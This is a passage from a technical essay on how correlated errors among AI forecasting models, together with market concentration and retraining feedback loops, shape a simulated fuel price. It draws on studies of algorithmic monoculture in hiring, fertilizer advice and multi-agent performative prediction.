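We can express the correlation as a loss of models. Independent models with equal shares, m in number, would give the price a variance of c²s²/m. Setting this equal to the variance of n correlated models and solving for m gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) r).

Here m is the effective number of models. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones. As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never exceeds it, so at a correlation of 0.5, any number of models is equivalent to at most two independent ones. The limit is 10 at a correlation of 0.1 and 100 at 0.01.

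The idea comes from research on combining sources of information. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper limits remarkably low. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) arrives at the ceiling of 1/r for a large group of equally good experts with equal correlations. The formula is also used for language models. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models' votes counted as only about 1.6 independent evaluations.

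In all of these cases, somebody combines the answers and can give less weight to a source that repeats the others. Nobody does this in the fuel market. The forecasts combine in the price through the orders they cause, and their weights depend on who uses which model and how strongly those users react.

### Unequal market shares

Let model m have a share qₘ of the total constant, with the shares adding up to 1. Its error then moves the price by c qₘ eₘ. If the errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the price is

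c²s² (q₁² + q₂² + …).

The sum in brackets is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (H), which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. H is 1 when one model has every user and 1/n when n models have equal shares, so 1/H is the effective number of independent models. H is also the probability that two users, drawn at random in proportion to their constants, rely on the same model.

With correlated errors, each pair of different models adds its covariance. The products of the shares of different models add up to 1 − H, so the variance becomes c²s² [H + r(1 − H)], which is the same as

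c²s² [(1 − r)H + r].

This is the earlier formula with H in place of 1/n.

Most use of AI assistants is concentrated in a few models. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026), ChatGPT had 56.4 per cent of web visits to AI assistants in September 2026, Gemini 25.0, Claude 9.6, DeepSeek 3.4, Grok 2.3, Copilot 1.5 and Perplexity 0.9. The squares of these shares, written as fractions, add up to 0.39, which is equivalent to about 2.6 models with equal shares. If the households in the fuel market chose their assistants in these proportions, reacted alike and received forecasts with independent errors, the price would have a standard deviation of 5.0 cents. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would be 6.7 cents.

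ChatGPT alone contributes 0.32 of the 0.39, so the index depends mostly on the market leader. Its share had been 71.8 per cent in October 2025, when the market was equivalent to fewer than 1.9 models with equal shares. The four smallest assistants together contribute about 0.002, so splitting them into forty would hardly change the index.

The index also depends on what is counted. Infobae's figures cover only browser visits and leave out apps, programming interfaces and assistants built into other products, which puts Copilot in particular at a disadvantage. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports a study by the marketing agency Graphite that also used data from the analytics firm Similarweb but included app visits. In that study, ChatGPT's share was 81.4 per cent for July to September 2026. With the study's other shares, H is 0.67 and the market is equivalent to only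 1.5 equal models. The formula uses each model's share of the influence on a particular outcome, which neither count measures. A model with few users has a large share of that influence if those users buy most of the oil.

A few large firms can prevent random shocks from cancelling across an economy. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, applied the same sum of squares to firms. If an economy consisted of a million equal firms whose growth varied independently with a standard deviation of 12 per cent a year, total output would vary by only 0.012 per cent. Using the sales of American firms in 2008, Gabaix calculated 0.63 per cent, about the same as for an economy of 350 equal firms.

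Gabaix also showed that cancellation can be much slower than under the square-root rule. American firm sizes roughly follow Zipf's law: the second-largest firm is about half as large as the largest, the third-largest about a third as large, and so on. With this distribution, fluctuations shrink in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of firms. Going from one million firms to ten million reduces them by about 14 per cent, compared with 68 per cent under the square-root rule.

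This result depends on how a firm's shocks change as it grows. If each new Walmart supermarket had independent shocks, a larger Walmart would fluctuate less relative to its size. Gabaix assumes that new supermarkets experience the same shocks as the rest of Walmart, and the data he cites roughly support this. The corresponding assumption is safer for forecasting models, because a model that gains a million users gives them the same errors it gives its existing users.

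### When the most accurate model is not the best one for everybody

Spreading users over several models usually means that some of them get a less accurate one. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) weighs this loss of accuracy against the benefit of cancellation. In the paper's model, the recommendations don't change what they predict. Farms affect one another only because the total amount of fertilizer matters to society as well as to the farm that spreads it.

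Each of n farms follows one model. The error in its recommendation is the sum of a common error, which all farms using the same model receive, and an error specific to the farm. Let vₘ be the mean squared error of model m, and ρ the fraction of it that comes from the common error. Farm-specific errors are independent of one another, and so, at first, are the common errors of different models. If a share qₘ of the farms uses model m, the total loss is

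½ Σ qₘvₘ + (λ/2) [ρ Σ qₘ²vₘ + ((1 − ρ)/n) Σ qₘvₘ].

The first term is the farms' average loss. The second penalizes the square of the average error across all farms, with weight λ. Inside the brackets, the farm-specific part shrinks as 1/n, while the common part depends on the squared shares. If all models are equally accurate, the common part is proportional to H, so equal shares are best and a single model for everybody is worst.

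If one model is more accurate than another, we can start with every farm on the better model and move a small share x to the other. The farms' own loss rises by x(v₂ − v₁)/2. The common part of the penalty goes from λρv₁/2 to about λρv₁(1 − 2x)/2, a fall of λρv₁x. The second model's own common error adds only a term in x², which is negligible for small x. With many farms, the move therefore pays when

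λ > (v₂ − v₁) / (2ρv₁).

Above this threshold, the most accurate model is still the best choice for each farm, but it is no longer the best one for all of them to use. If the second model's mean squared error is 10 per cent higher and ρ is 0.25, the threshold is 0.2.

Belgaid used accuracy figures for nine types of machine-learning model on five Moroccan cereal crops and considered the three most accurate for each crop. At ρ = 0.25, the thresholds ranged from 0.35 for silage maize, where the second-best model had 17 per cent more squared error than the best, to 2.34 for irrigated wheat, where the second-best had more than twice the squared error of the best. Belgaid then set λ to 20 and looked for the shares that minimised the total loss without raising the farms' average squared error by more than 10 per cent.

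This reduced the modelled loss by 10.9 to 41.5 per cent, with an average of 19.4 per cent, compared with using the best model everywhere. The best model was kept on 57 per cent of farms for silage maize and 92 per cent for irrigated wheat, because the alternatives for wheat were much worse. Giving each of the three models a third of the farms also reduced the loss, but it raised the farms' average squared error by 23 to 99 per cent.

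These percentages mostly reflect the assumptions. Belgaid says that the accuracy figures cannot identify ρ, λ or the correlations between models, all of which are assumed. With ρ at 0.25 and λ at 20, common errors account for about five sixths of the total loss when everybody uses the best model, so diversification is almost certain to look beneficial. At λ = 0 it brings no gain. The accuracy figures measure how well a model reproduces the output of an existing recommendation tool, not how crops respond to the fertilizer.

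The result also depends on the models' common errors being independent. When Belgaid assumed a correlation of 0.5 between them, the reductions fell to between 1.2 and 15.9 per cent, and at 0.95 and above no material gain remained. For most of the crops the gain disappears at a lower correlation, because a less accurate model has to be different enough to make up for its larger errors. If we add the correlation to the threshold condition, a small move to the second-best model stops helping at a correlation of about 0.6 for irrigated wheat and about 0.91 for silage maize.

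### What a curved response leaves behind

McDiarmid's inequality keeps the price close to its mean, but that mean may not be the price that accurate forecasts would produce. The two are equal when the response is linear but differ when it is curved, even if the errors are independent and average zero.

Suppose households react less strongly to each further rise when the forecast is already high, perhaps because their tanks are nearly full. The slope of the response is 0.8 at a forecast of 100, falling by 0.01 for each cent above that and rising by 0.01 for each cent below. If everybody sees 100, the price is 100. The price is 107.5 if everybody sees 110, and 91.5 if everybody sees 90. If half of the households see 110 and the other half see 90, the forecast errors cancel, but the price is the average of 107.5 and 91.5, which is 99.5 instead of 100.

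In general, a household whose forecast is off by e contributes in proportion to

f(p + e) ≈ f(p) + f′(p) e + ½ f″(p) e².

The middle term vanishes when averaged over many households because the errors average to zero. The average of e² is the error variance s², so a bias of ½ f″(p) s² remains. In the example, this is ½ × (−0.01) × 100 = −0.5 cents. Adding households doesn't reduce it. If the models are retrained on the price, the bias feeds back into their forecasts, and the price settles about 2.7 cents too low.

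The bias limits how far averaging helps. With N households and independent errors, the random part of the price has a standard deviation of about 8/√N cents, which equals the half-cent bias when N is 256. Above 256, the random part keeps shrinking, but the total error hardly falls. With 10,000 households, the bias is about six times the random part.

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, tested this with responses from a language model. The test was based on EconAgent, a simulated economy in which a language model decides each month whether each household works and how much it consumes. Itkin put the household prompts to a DeepSeek model, fitted a simple formula to its answers, and used the formula in place of the language model to simulate populations of any size. Itkin then gave each simulated household an economic signal with an error and measured how far the population's average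 response was from the response to the correct signal.

The consumption response was nearly linear, and with independent errors the gap shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of households. Itkin calculates that the random part would equal the bias only at about 25,000 households. The decision to work levelled off strongly as the signal changed. For that decision, the gap stayed at 0.018, on a scale from 0 to 1, for all populations from 100 to 3,200, and the calculated point where the random part equals the bias was only about 29 households.

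Itkin had predicted that the gap would shrink in both cases and explained the failure by curvature only afterwards. That alone would be weak evidence, but a further test supported the explanation. Itkin divided the households into communities and gave everyone in a community the same error, as separate models with equal shares would. For consumption, adding households to a fixed number of communities didn't help, while adding communities reduced the gap by the square-root rule. For work, going from 5 communities to 80 reduced the gap by a factor of 1.93, close to the factor of about 2.0 expected with curvature and well below the 4 expected without it.

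The crossover of 29 is a rough figure. Itkin got about 140 for the same responses by reading it directly from the simulation. The crossover also varies with the language model, ranging from about 140 to about 100,000 across thirteen sets of answers from models by five companies. These figures rest on formulas fitted to how language models play households, so they show that the effect can be large, but not how large it is for people.

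When everybody reacts to the same forecast, anyone who knows that forecast and the response curve can calculate the price without this bias. With separate forecasts, one also needs to know how widely they are spread. If a shared model's errors had a standard deviation of 10 cents, the average price over many months would still be about half a cent too low, but swings of 8 cents would hide the bias.

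In the auction from the previous section, where the highest of 10,000 bids sets the price, independent errors are far worse than a shared one. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 cents. A shared error moves all bids up or down together, so the average price over many auctions doesn't change. With independent errors, the highest bid is about 38 cents too high on average, and it varies by only about 3 cents between auctions.

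## How independent are the AI models that people consult?

AI models from different companies make many of the same errors. In forecasting, the measured correlation between two models' errors is often between 0.5 and 0.8, although part of it comes from how researchers calculate it. With correlations that high, the fuel price is only a little steadier when people use five models than when they all use one.

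### Errors on forecasting questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions from the online forecasting platform Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The outcomes were already known. Each model gave a probability of "yes", and Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) to get the error. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and Gemini's had a correlation of about 0.75 with each of the other two, for a mean of 0.77 across the three pairs. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research, which used different questions.

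The models were newer than many of the questions, so their training data may have contained some answers. Spiro flagged the 154 questions that all three models got right with more than 95 per cent confidence. Without those questions, the mean correlation was 0.78.

At a correlation of 0.77, the formula for the effective number of models gives 1.2 for three models and never more than 1.3, however many models there are. Spiro gives 1.3 for three models, but that is the upper limit. In the fuel market, five models with this correlation would leave the price with a standard deviation of 7.2 cents, compared with 3.6 cents for five independent models and 8 cents for a single shared one.

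However, 0.77 is probably too high for this purpose. Both errors in a pair contain the same outcome, and this alone makes them correlated. If the answer is yes, no forecast can be too high, and if it is no, none can be too low. Suppose two people independently write down random numbers between 0 and 1, and half of the answers are yes. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each guess has a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

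(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

Two people who know nothing and have nothing in common would therefore score about the same as Gemini and GPT-4o.

In the fuel market, a surprise that is in nobody's forecast can't make anybody buy early, so the price error depends on the forecasts' avoidable errors, meaning how far they are from the best forecast possible at the time. We can use Spiro's figures to estimate roughly how correlated these avoidable errors are between models. The models had mean squared errors of 0.161 to 0.183, while the Metaculus crowd had 0.084. If all of the crowd's error was unavoidable, we can subtract 0.084 from the variance of each model's errors and from the covariance of each pair, which gives a mean correlation of about 0.5. The crowd probably made some avoidable errors too, in which case we have subtracted too much and the correlation is higher. With a correlation of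 0.5, five models leave the price with a standard deviation of 6.2 cents.

The three models in Spiro's study are now several generations old. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares four Claude models and two Qwen models on more than 2,000 events from the prediction market Polymarket. It measures the correlation between models' squared errors, which would be zero for two random guessers. About half of the events came before the models' training cutoff, the date when their training data end.

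| Pairs of models | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with Claude | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Qwen with Qwen | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Claude with Qwen | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| All pairs | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The errors were more alike on events that could not have been in the models' training data. The paper's explanation is that on unfamiliar questions the models all give probabilities close to how often such events usually happen. These figures also partly reflect luck, because all the models have large errors when an event happens that they all rated unlikely. Choosing models from different companies helped, but with a correlation of 0.53, any number of models is still equivalent to at most about 1.9 independent ones.

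Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested newer models on 113 Metaculus questions. They measured how far apart the models' forecasts were, not how their errors correlated. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and an open model the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more from the rest. The researchers then tried all 101 permitted ways of averaging five forecasts from these models. The best combination used the specially trained model twice and Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok once each. Excluding Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, although Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. With only 113 questions, the ranking is more reliable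 than the exact score differences.

Models can also agree because they receive the same information. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, by the forecasting company Good Judgment, quotes the managers of the ForecastBench benchmark, who found that several language models copy market forecasts included in their prompts. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's, and 26 of 122 matched exactly. If five fuel-price models all look up the same futures price, an error in that price reaches every household, however differently the companies built their models.

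When models don't copy the market, their errors can differ considerably from the market's. *TimeSeek* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the absolute errors of ten models and those of prediction markets. Intellect-3, the model with the lowest correlation, did poorly on the most uncertain questions, so a low correlation can simply mean that a model makes additional mistakes.

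Numerical forecasts like the fuel forecast have the same problem as probability forecasts. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found it in rough numerical estimates. The problem also affects other kinds of models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found highly correlated errors among the models that forecast American COVID-19 cases between July 2020 and December 2022.

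### When models choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests allow comparisons among far more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. On Hugging Face, when both models were wrong, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On Helm, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent.

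Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict this agreement. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same basic architecture. If two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was about 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on Helm. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. So as models improve, they may make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may be common to several models.

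When models make the same mistakes, voting among them can be worse than relying on the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which model that is.

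### Agreement between hiring systems

Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. But the firms were all filling the same job, so perfect rankings would have led them all to interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75 per cent. A high exclusion rate therefore shows that the models rank applicants similarly, but not that they make the same errors.

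In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied hiring algorithms in actual use. The vendor pymetrics had applicants play online games and trained a separate model for each client to recommend applicants based on their results. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The models rejected 41.8 per cent of applications on average. If the decisions on each person had been independent, about 3 per cent of those who applied for four positions would have been rejected for all four, but 10 per cent were. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none.

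For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected by every company was what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had designed the applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and some would receive many rejections even from employers with nothing in common. The amount by which the models' rate exceeds the rate expected from independent decisions therefore reflects both the common vendor and real differences between applicants.

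Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only for positions related to their actual applications, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

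Gorecki and Hardt (2025) reach a similar middle position in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*. They tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four variations of the prompt. The models were similar, but few people got a bad result from all of them. Changing the prompt made even a single model's predictions vary somewhat.

### Many copies of one model

Such variation also means that two households can get different forecasts from the same model, so each forecast has its own error in addition to the error shared by all the model's forecasts.

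Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, show how little the combined choices of large groups of agents vary. For each of 13 language models, they created 1,440 agents with different ages, genders, countries and musical tastes. Each agent chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend, without seeing the other agents' choices. The researchers split each model's agents at random into two groups of 720, 1,000 times, and compared each song's share of the recommendations in the two groups. For every model, the shares were nearly the same.

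People in an earlier experiment with the same basic design were only slightly less consistent, so this stability isn't unique to AI. But if ten thousand households consult copies of one model, they all share its error. Asking the model more often removes random variation in its answers but not the shared error.

The stability disappeared when the agents could see how many recommendations each song had already received. Groups of agents running on the same model then ended up with different favourites. With all 13 models, when the most popular songs also came first in the list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its popularity among isolated agents did. Copies of a model that can observe each other may therefore add a random common error, because they imitate one another's early choices.

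### The dispute over baselines

To say that models agree too much, we need a baseline for how much they would agree if they were independent. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the conclusion depends heavily on which baseline we choose. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

A simple baseline for how often two models agree uses only their accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 80 per cent of the time should both be right or both be wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of questions. But suppose that half of the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while on the other half each model is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Each is still right 80 per cent of the time overall, but they now agree on 76 per cent of questions. The extra 8 points come entirely from differences in difficulty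 between questions.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the Helm and Hugging Face data with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. Most of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement without assuming any dependence between models. Choosing a baseline therefore requires a view about which kinds of agreement we should expect.

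The measured correlation also depends on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed uncorrelated. If similar models all fail on a question, the statistical model attributes the failures to the question's difficulty. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got such questions right. Analysing only similar models can therefore hide their correlation. For Helm, which contains many models from large companies, Jo and colleagues can't tell whether the models are independent or all alike. The Hugging Face models fell into two groups that matched their developers and model families better than they matched subject skills, so the researchers conclude that some real dependence exists there.

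People are another possible baseline. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), for example, compares agreement among models with agreement among readers on choices that have no correct answer. Such a comparison depends on which people we choose.

For the fuel market, it doesn't matter why the models agree. If every model is 10 cents too low in a month that is hard to forecast, the price falls by 8 cents, whether the models share training data or the month would have misled anyone. Correcting for difficulty would remove the shared error that moves the price. If a hard month instead makes some forecasts too high and others too low, the larger errors still partly cancel. The relevant correlation is therefore between signed errors, after removing what nobody could have foreseen but keeping the effect of difficulty. Spiro's 0.77 includes too much luck, and the corrected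 figures of Jo and colleagues leave out too much shared error. The corrected figures are better for finding out whether different training would make models more independent.

### Which objections apply to a price?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared algorithms are as harmful as critics claim, even when all decisions agree. Their main example is hiring. If the number of jobs is fixed and 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten candidates remain without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety, though sharing an algorithm may change which ten. A candidate who loses a job to someone else can still get the next one, because the winner is no longer competing.

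This reply works because jobs are limited. It doesn't apply to the fuel market, where one household's error doesn't prevent another from making the same one. Hedden and Raghavan find it more convincing to object that a shared algorithm loses the benefit of combining different judgements. The fuel market suffers this loss too, because errors from a shared model don't cancel out.

They also suggest combining many algorithms into one shared system, though they are unsure whether this is practical. In the fuel market, it would work as well as separate models. If everyone sees the average of five models' forecasts and the response is linear, the price has the same standard deviation as when each model serves a fifth of the market, which is 7.2 cents at a correlation of 0.77. The households also get a slightly better forecast, with a standard deviation of 9 cents instead of 10. The number of models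 behind the forecasts and the correlation between them matter more here than whether households see one forecast or five.

### Do people follow the models?

Correlated errors affect the price only if people act on the forecasts. Spiro looked for such an effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after the start of February 2023. The crowd tended to move towards the language models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But both the crowd and the models could have been moving towards the truth.

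Spiro therefore estimated the pull of the models while controlling for the pull of the actual outcome. The coefficient was 0.023 (p = 0.36), which means that when the models' forecast was 10 percentage points above the crowd's earlier one, the crowd moved up by an extra 0.23 points. For that gap, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.27 points away from the models to 0.73 points towards them.

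This is weak evidence that people ignore AI forecasts. The test had about 23 per cent power, so it would miss a real effect of this size about three times in four. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would give 80 per cent power, but the reported standard error implies about 1,300. Spiro also collected the models' forecasts in 2025, from systems that nobody could have consulted in early 2023.

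The Metaculus forecasters were also unusually skilled. Their mean squared error was about half that of the best model in the study, so they had little reason to defer to AI. Skilled forecasters have more reason to defer now. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems probably forecast as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

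In a third study, Spiro compared the biases of people and models across five subjects, such as technology and health. Before ChatGPT, people's biases and the models' biases had a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by about 25 percentage points. After ChatGPT, the correlation fell to −0.28, the opposite of what we would expect if people had adopted the models' biases. With only five subjects, however, the change was not statistically significant.

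Spiro thinks the models learned human biases from their training data. If so, even households that use AI and households that don't could make correlated errors about fuel prices. A household that ignores every model might still overestimate the price because of the same biases, and buy early along with everyone else.

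## Do separate models make the self-consistent forecast unique?

Separate models don't make the self-consistent forecast unique if they all forecast the same outcome. When every household in the fuel market has its own model and all the models retrain on the same price, the self-consistent forecasts are the same as those of one shared model, and retraining converges under the same condition. The answer changes when each model forecasts a local outcome that only its own users can affect. Each model then has its own feedback loop, and whether they all converge depends on the largest single influence constant.

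### Many models, one price

Let pᵢ be the forecast that household i's model publishes. The price is G(p₁, …, pₙ), and next month every model publishes that price as its new forecast. The forecasts may differ in the first month, but they are equal from the second month on. The market then follows the shared-model equation, in which each forecast p leads to the next forecast F(p).

A list of forecasts comes true only if each forecast equals the price. Since there is only one price, all the forecasts must be equal, and their shared value p must satisfy p = F(p). If the response is nonlinear in a way that gives one shared model self-consistent forecasts of 40, 100 and 160, ten thousand separate models have the same three.

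If a market has a total constant of 1.2 and F(p) = −20 + 1.2p, the only self-consistent forecast is 100. Each of the 10,000 households' models has a constant of 0.00012. If one model retrained while the others kept their forecasts fixed, its forecast would settle almost at once, but when all of them retrain, the gap between the price and 100 grows by 20 per cent a month.

Random errors cancel when the forecasts are averaged, which delays this but doesn't prevent it. If the models start with independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 cents, their average is typically off by 0.1 cents and the first month's price by 0.12 cents. The price error passes 10 cents in the 26th month. With a shared model that starts 10 cents too high, the price is 12 cents off in the first month.

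Retraining at different times also slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. If a tenth of the models retrain each month, in rotation, households act on prices between one and ten months old, and the gap grows by about 3.5 per cent a month instead of 20.

We can write the feedback as a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is how much the outcome that model i forecasts moves when model j's forecast rises by one cent. With a single price, every row is the same list of per-user constants, c₁, …, cₙ. Multiplying this matrix by a list of forecast errors gives a list in which every entry is c₁e₁ + … + cₙeₙ, and each further multiplication multiplies that list by the total c. The spectral radius of a matrix, its largest absolute eigenvalue, determines whether repeated feedback dies out or grows. Here the spectral radius is c, however small the individual entries are.

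### Many models, many prices

Now suppose the households live in a hundred villages, each with its own dealer, price and model, and orders in one village don't affect prices in another. The feedback matrix has the villages' constants on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so its spectral radius is the largest of those constants. If one village has a constant of 1.2 and the others 0.8, retraining fails in that village and works in the rest.

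A shared model can help here. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents* (Li, Yau and Wai, 2022) studies agents that each serve their own users but want to agree on one common model. One example is a spam filter for several regional mail servers, where users adapt to the filter on their own server. For a common model, the condition for convergence involves only the average sensitivity of the user groups. The threshold is tight, because retraining diverges in some cases at or above it.

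Suppose a forecast p leads to a price of −10 + 1.2p in one village and 60 + 0.4p in another. With separate models, the first village's forecasts diverge under retraining. A common forecast that minimises the squared error over both villages is the average of the two prices, 25 + 0.8p. Retraining then converges to 125, because the second village's weaker response brings the average slope below 1. But a forecast of 125 produces a price of 140 in the first village and 110 in the second, so the forecast is stable but wrong in both, and each village gets a worse forecast than a self-consistent one would be.

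The servers can reach the common stable model without a central coordinator. In the scheme that Li and colleagues analyse, each server repeatedly averages its model with those of its neighbours, takes a small learning step on its own users' data and deploys the result immediately. The servers' models converge to that model if the average sensitivity is below the threshold. A poorly connected network slows convergence at first but doesn't change the long-run rate.

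### A condition for several forecasters

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) proved the first convergence theorem for several forecasters whose models jointly influence the data. In one of its examples, which has the same structure as the fuel market, several mapping apps forecast travel times on the same roads, drivers choose routes based on the forecasts, and the actual travel times depend on all the forecasts together.

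The proof extends the one for a single model. Suppose the list of all models' parameters moves by a Euclidean distance D. Forecaster i's data then move by at most γᵢD, which tilts the gradient of its loss by at most βᵢγᵢD. The Euclidean length of all n tilts together is at most D times the square root of β₁²γ₁² + … + βₙ²γₙ². If α is the curvature of the losses, the refitted models move by at most ρD, where

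ρ = √[(β₁γ₁/α)² + … + (βₙγₙ/α)²].

When ρ < 1, retraining is a contraction, so by Banach's theorem there is exactly one stable list of models and retraining converges to it. Narang and colleagues show that the same condition brings the models close to the stable list when forecasters take small, noisy learning steps instead of retraining fully. Forecasters that account for their own influence on the data generally end up with a different list.

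In the fuel market with a total of 0.8, every γᵢ is the Euclidean constant of 0.008, and β and α are equal, so ρ = √(10,000 × 0.008²) = 0.8, which is the total constant. The condition therefore cannot be improved for models that all forecast one price. But it is much too strict for the villages, because every village adds a term to the sum even if it has no effect on the others.

### One self-consistent forecast that nobody reaches

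Uniqueness doesn't guarantee that the models will converge to the self-consistent forecast. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, analyse agents that predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds that forecast a price and trade on their forecasts. Each agent's model assigns observable features non-negative weights that add up to 1. High predictions push the outcome down, and λᵢ measures agent i's influence. If no feature is a linear combination of the others, exactly one combination of models is stable, however large the total influence L = λ₁ + … + λₙ is.

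The agents retrain only partially. Each round they multiply every weight by a factor that depends on the gradient of the loss and then rescale the weights to add up to 1. A learning rate η sets the size of the step. Under some technical conditions, the agents converge to the stable models if η is small enough. But Piliouras and Yu prove that with two features and any fixed η, the system becomes chaotic once L is large enough. They call a system chaotic if it has uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together again and again but never stay together.

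In the proof, all the agents start with the same weights and learning rate, so they remain identical and a single number, the weight p on the first feature, describes the whole system. For large L, the map from one round's p to the next has a cycle of length three, which makes it chaotic by a 1975 theorem of Li and Yorke.

In the simulation, the stable weight is 0.7, and the system is chaotic at L = 14 and η = 0.05, even when the agents estimate the gradient from noisy samples. The map's slope at 0.7 is 1 − 4.2η(1 + L). The stable point attracts nearby paths only while this slope is above −1, which for η = 0.05 means L below about 8.5. At L = 14, the agents would have to lower η to about 0.03 to make the point attracting. Only the sum of the agents' influences matters, so fourteen agents with an influence of 1 each behave like 1,400 agents with an influence of 0.01 each.

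Moving forecasts only part of the way toward the last price helps here because the agents overshoot, but it doesn't help in a market where high forecasts raise the price. In the market F(p) = 220 − 1.2p, full retraining multiplies the gap to the self-consistent price of 100 by −1.2 each month, so the forecasts swing ever more widely. If each forecaster instead moves halfway from the old forecast to the last price, this multiplies the gap by −0.1, and the forecasts settle quickly. In the market F(p) = −20 + 1.2p, half-steps multiply the gap by 1.1 instead of 1.2. Smaller steps bring this factor closer to 1, but it stays above 1, so the forecasts keep moving away from 100.

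### Who affects whom

The condition of Narang and colleagues compresses all the influences into one number. *Network Effects in Performative Prediction Games* (2023) keeps more of the structure, and connects the existence of stable models with how strongly the agents cooperate. Mahrous and Di Pietro extend the idea to a wide class of losses. Their matrix Γ has the entries

Γᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ/μᵢ,

where aᵢⱼ is the most that agent i's gradient can change when agent j's model changes by one unit, and μᵢ is the curvature of agent i's loss. If the spectral radius of Γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable list of models and retraining converges to it.

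The proof first bounds how far one agent's best model can move when the models in use change from w to w′. The gradient at agent i's old best model was zero before the change. The new data can raise its size to at most aᵢ₁|w₁ − w₁′| + … + aᵢₙ|wₙ − wₙ′|. Since the loss has a curvature of at least μᵢ, the distance between the old and new best models is at most this sum divided by μᵢ.

We can apply this bound to every agent at once. Let d be the list of distances between two possible histories of the system, with one entry per agent. After one retraining, the new list is at most Γd, entry by entry, and after t retrainings it is at most Γᵗd. When the spectral radius of Γ is below 1, Γᵗ shrinks to zero as t grows.

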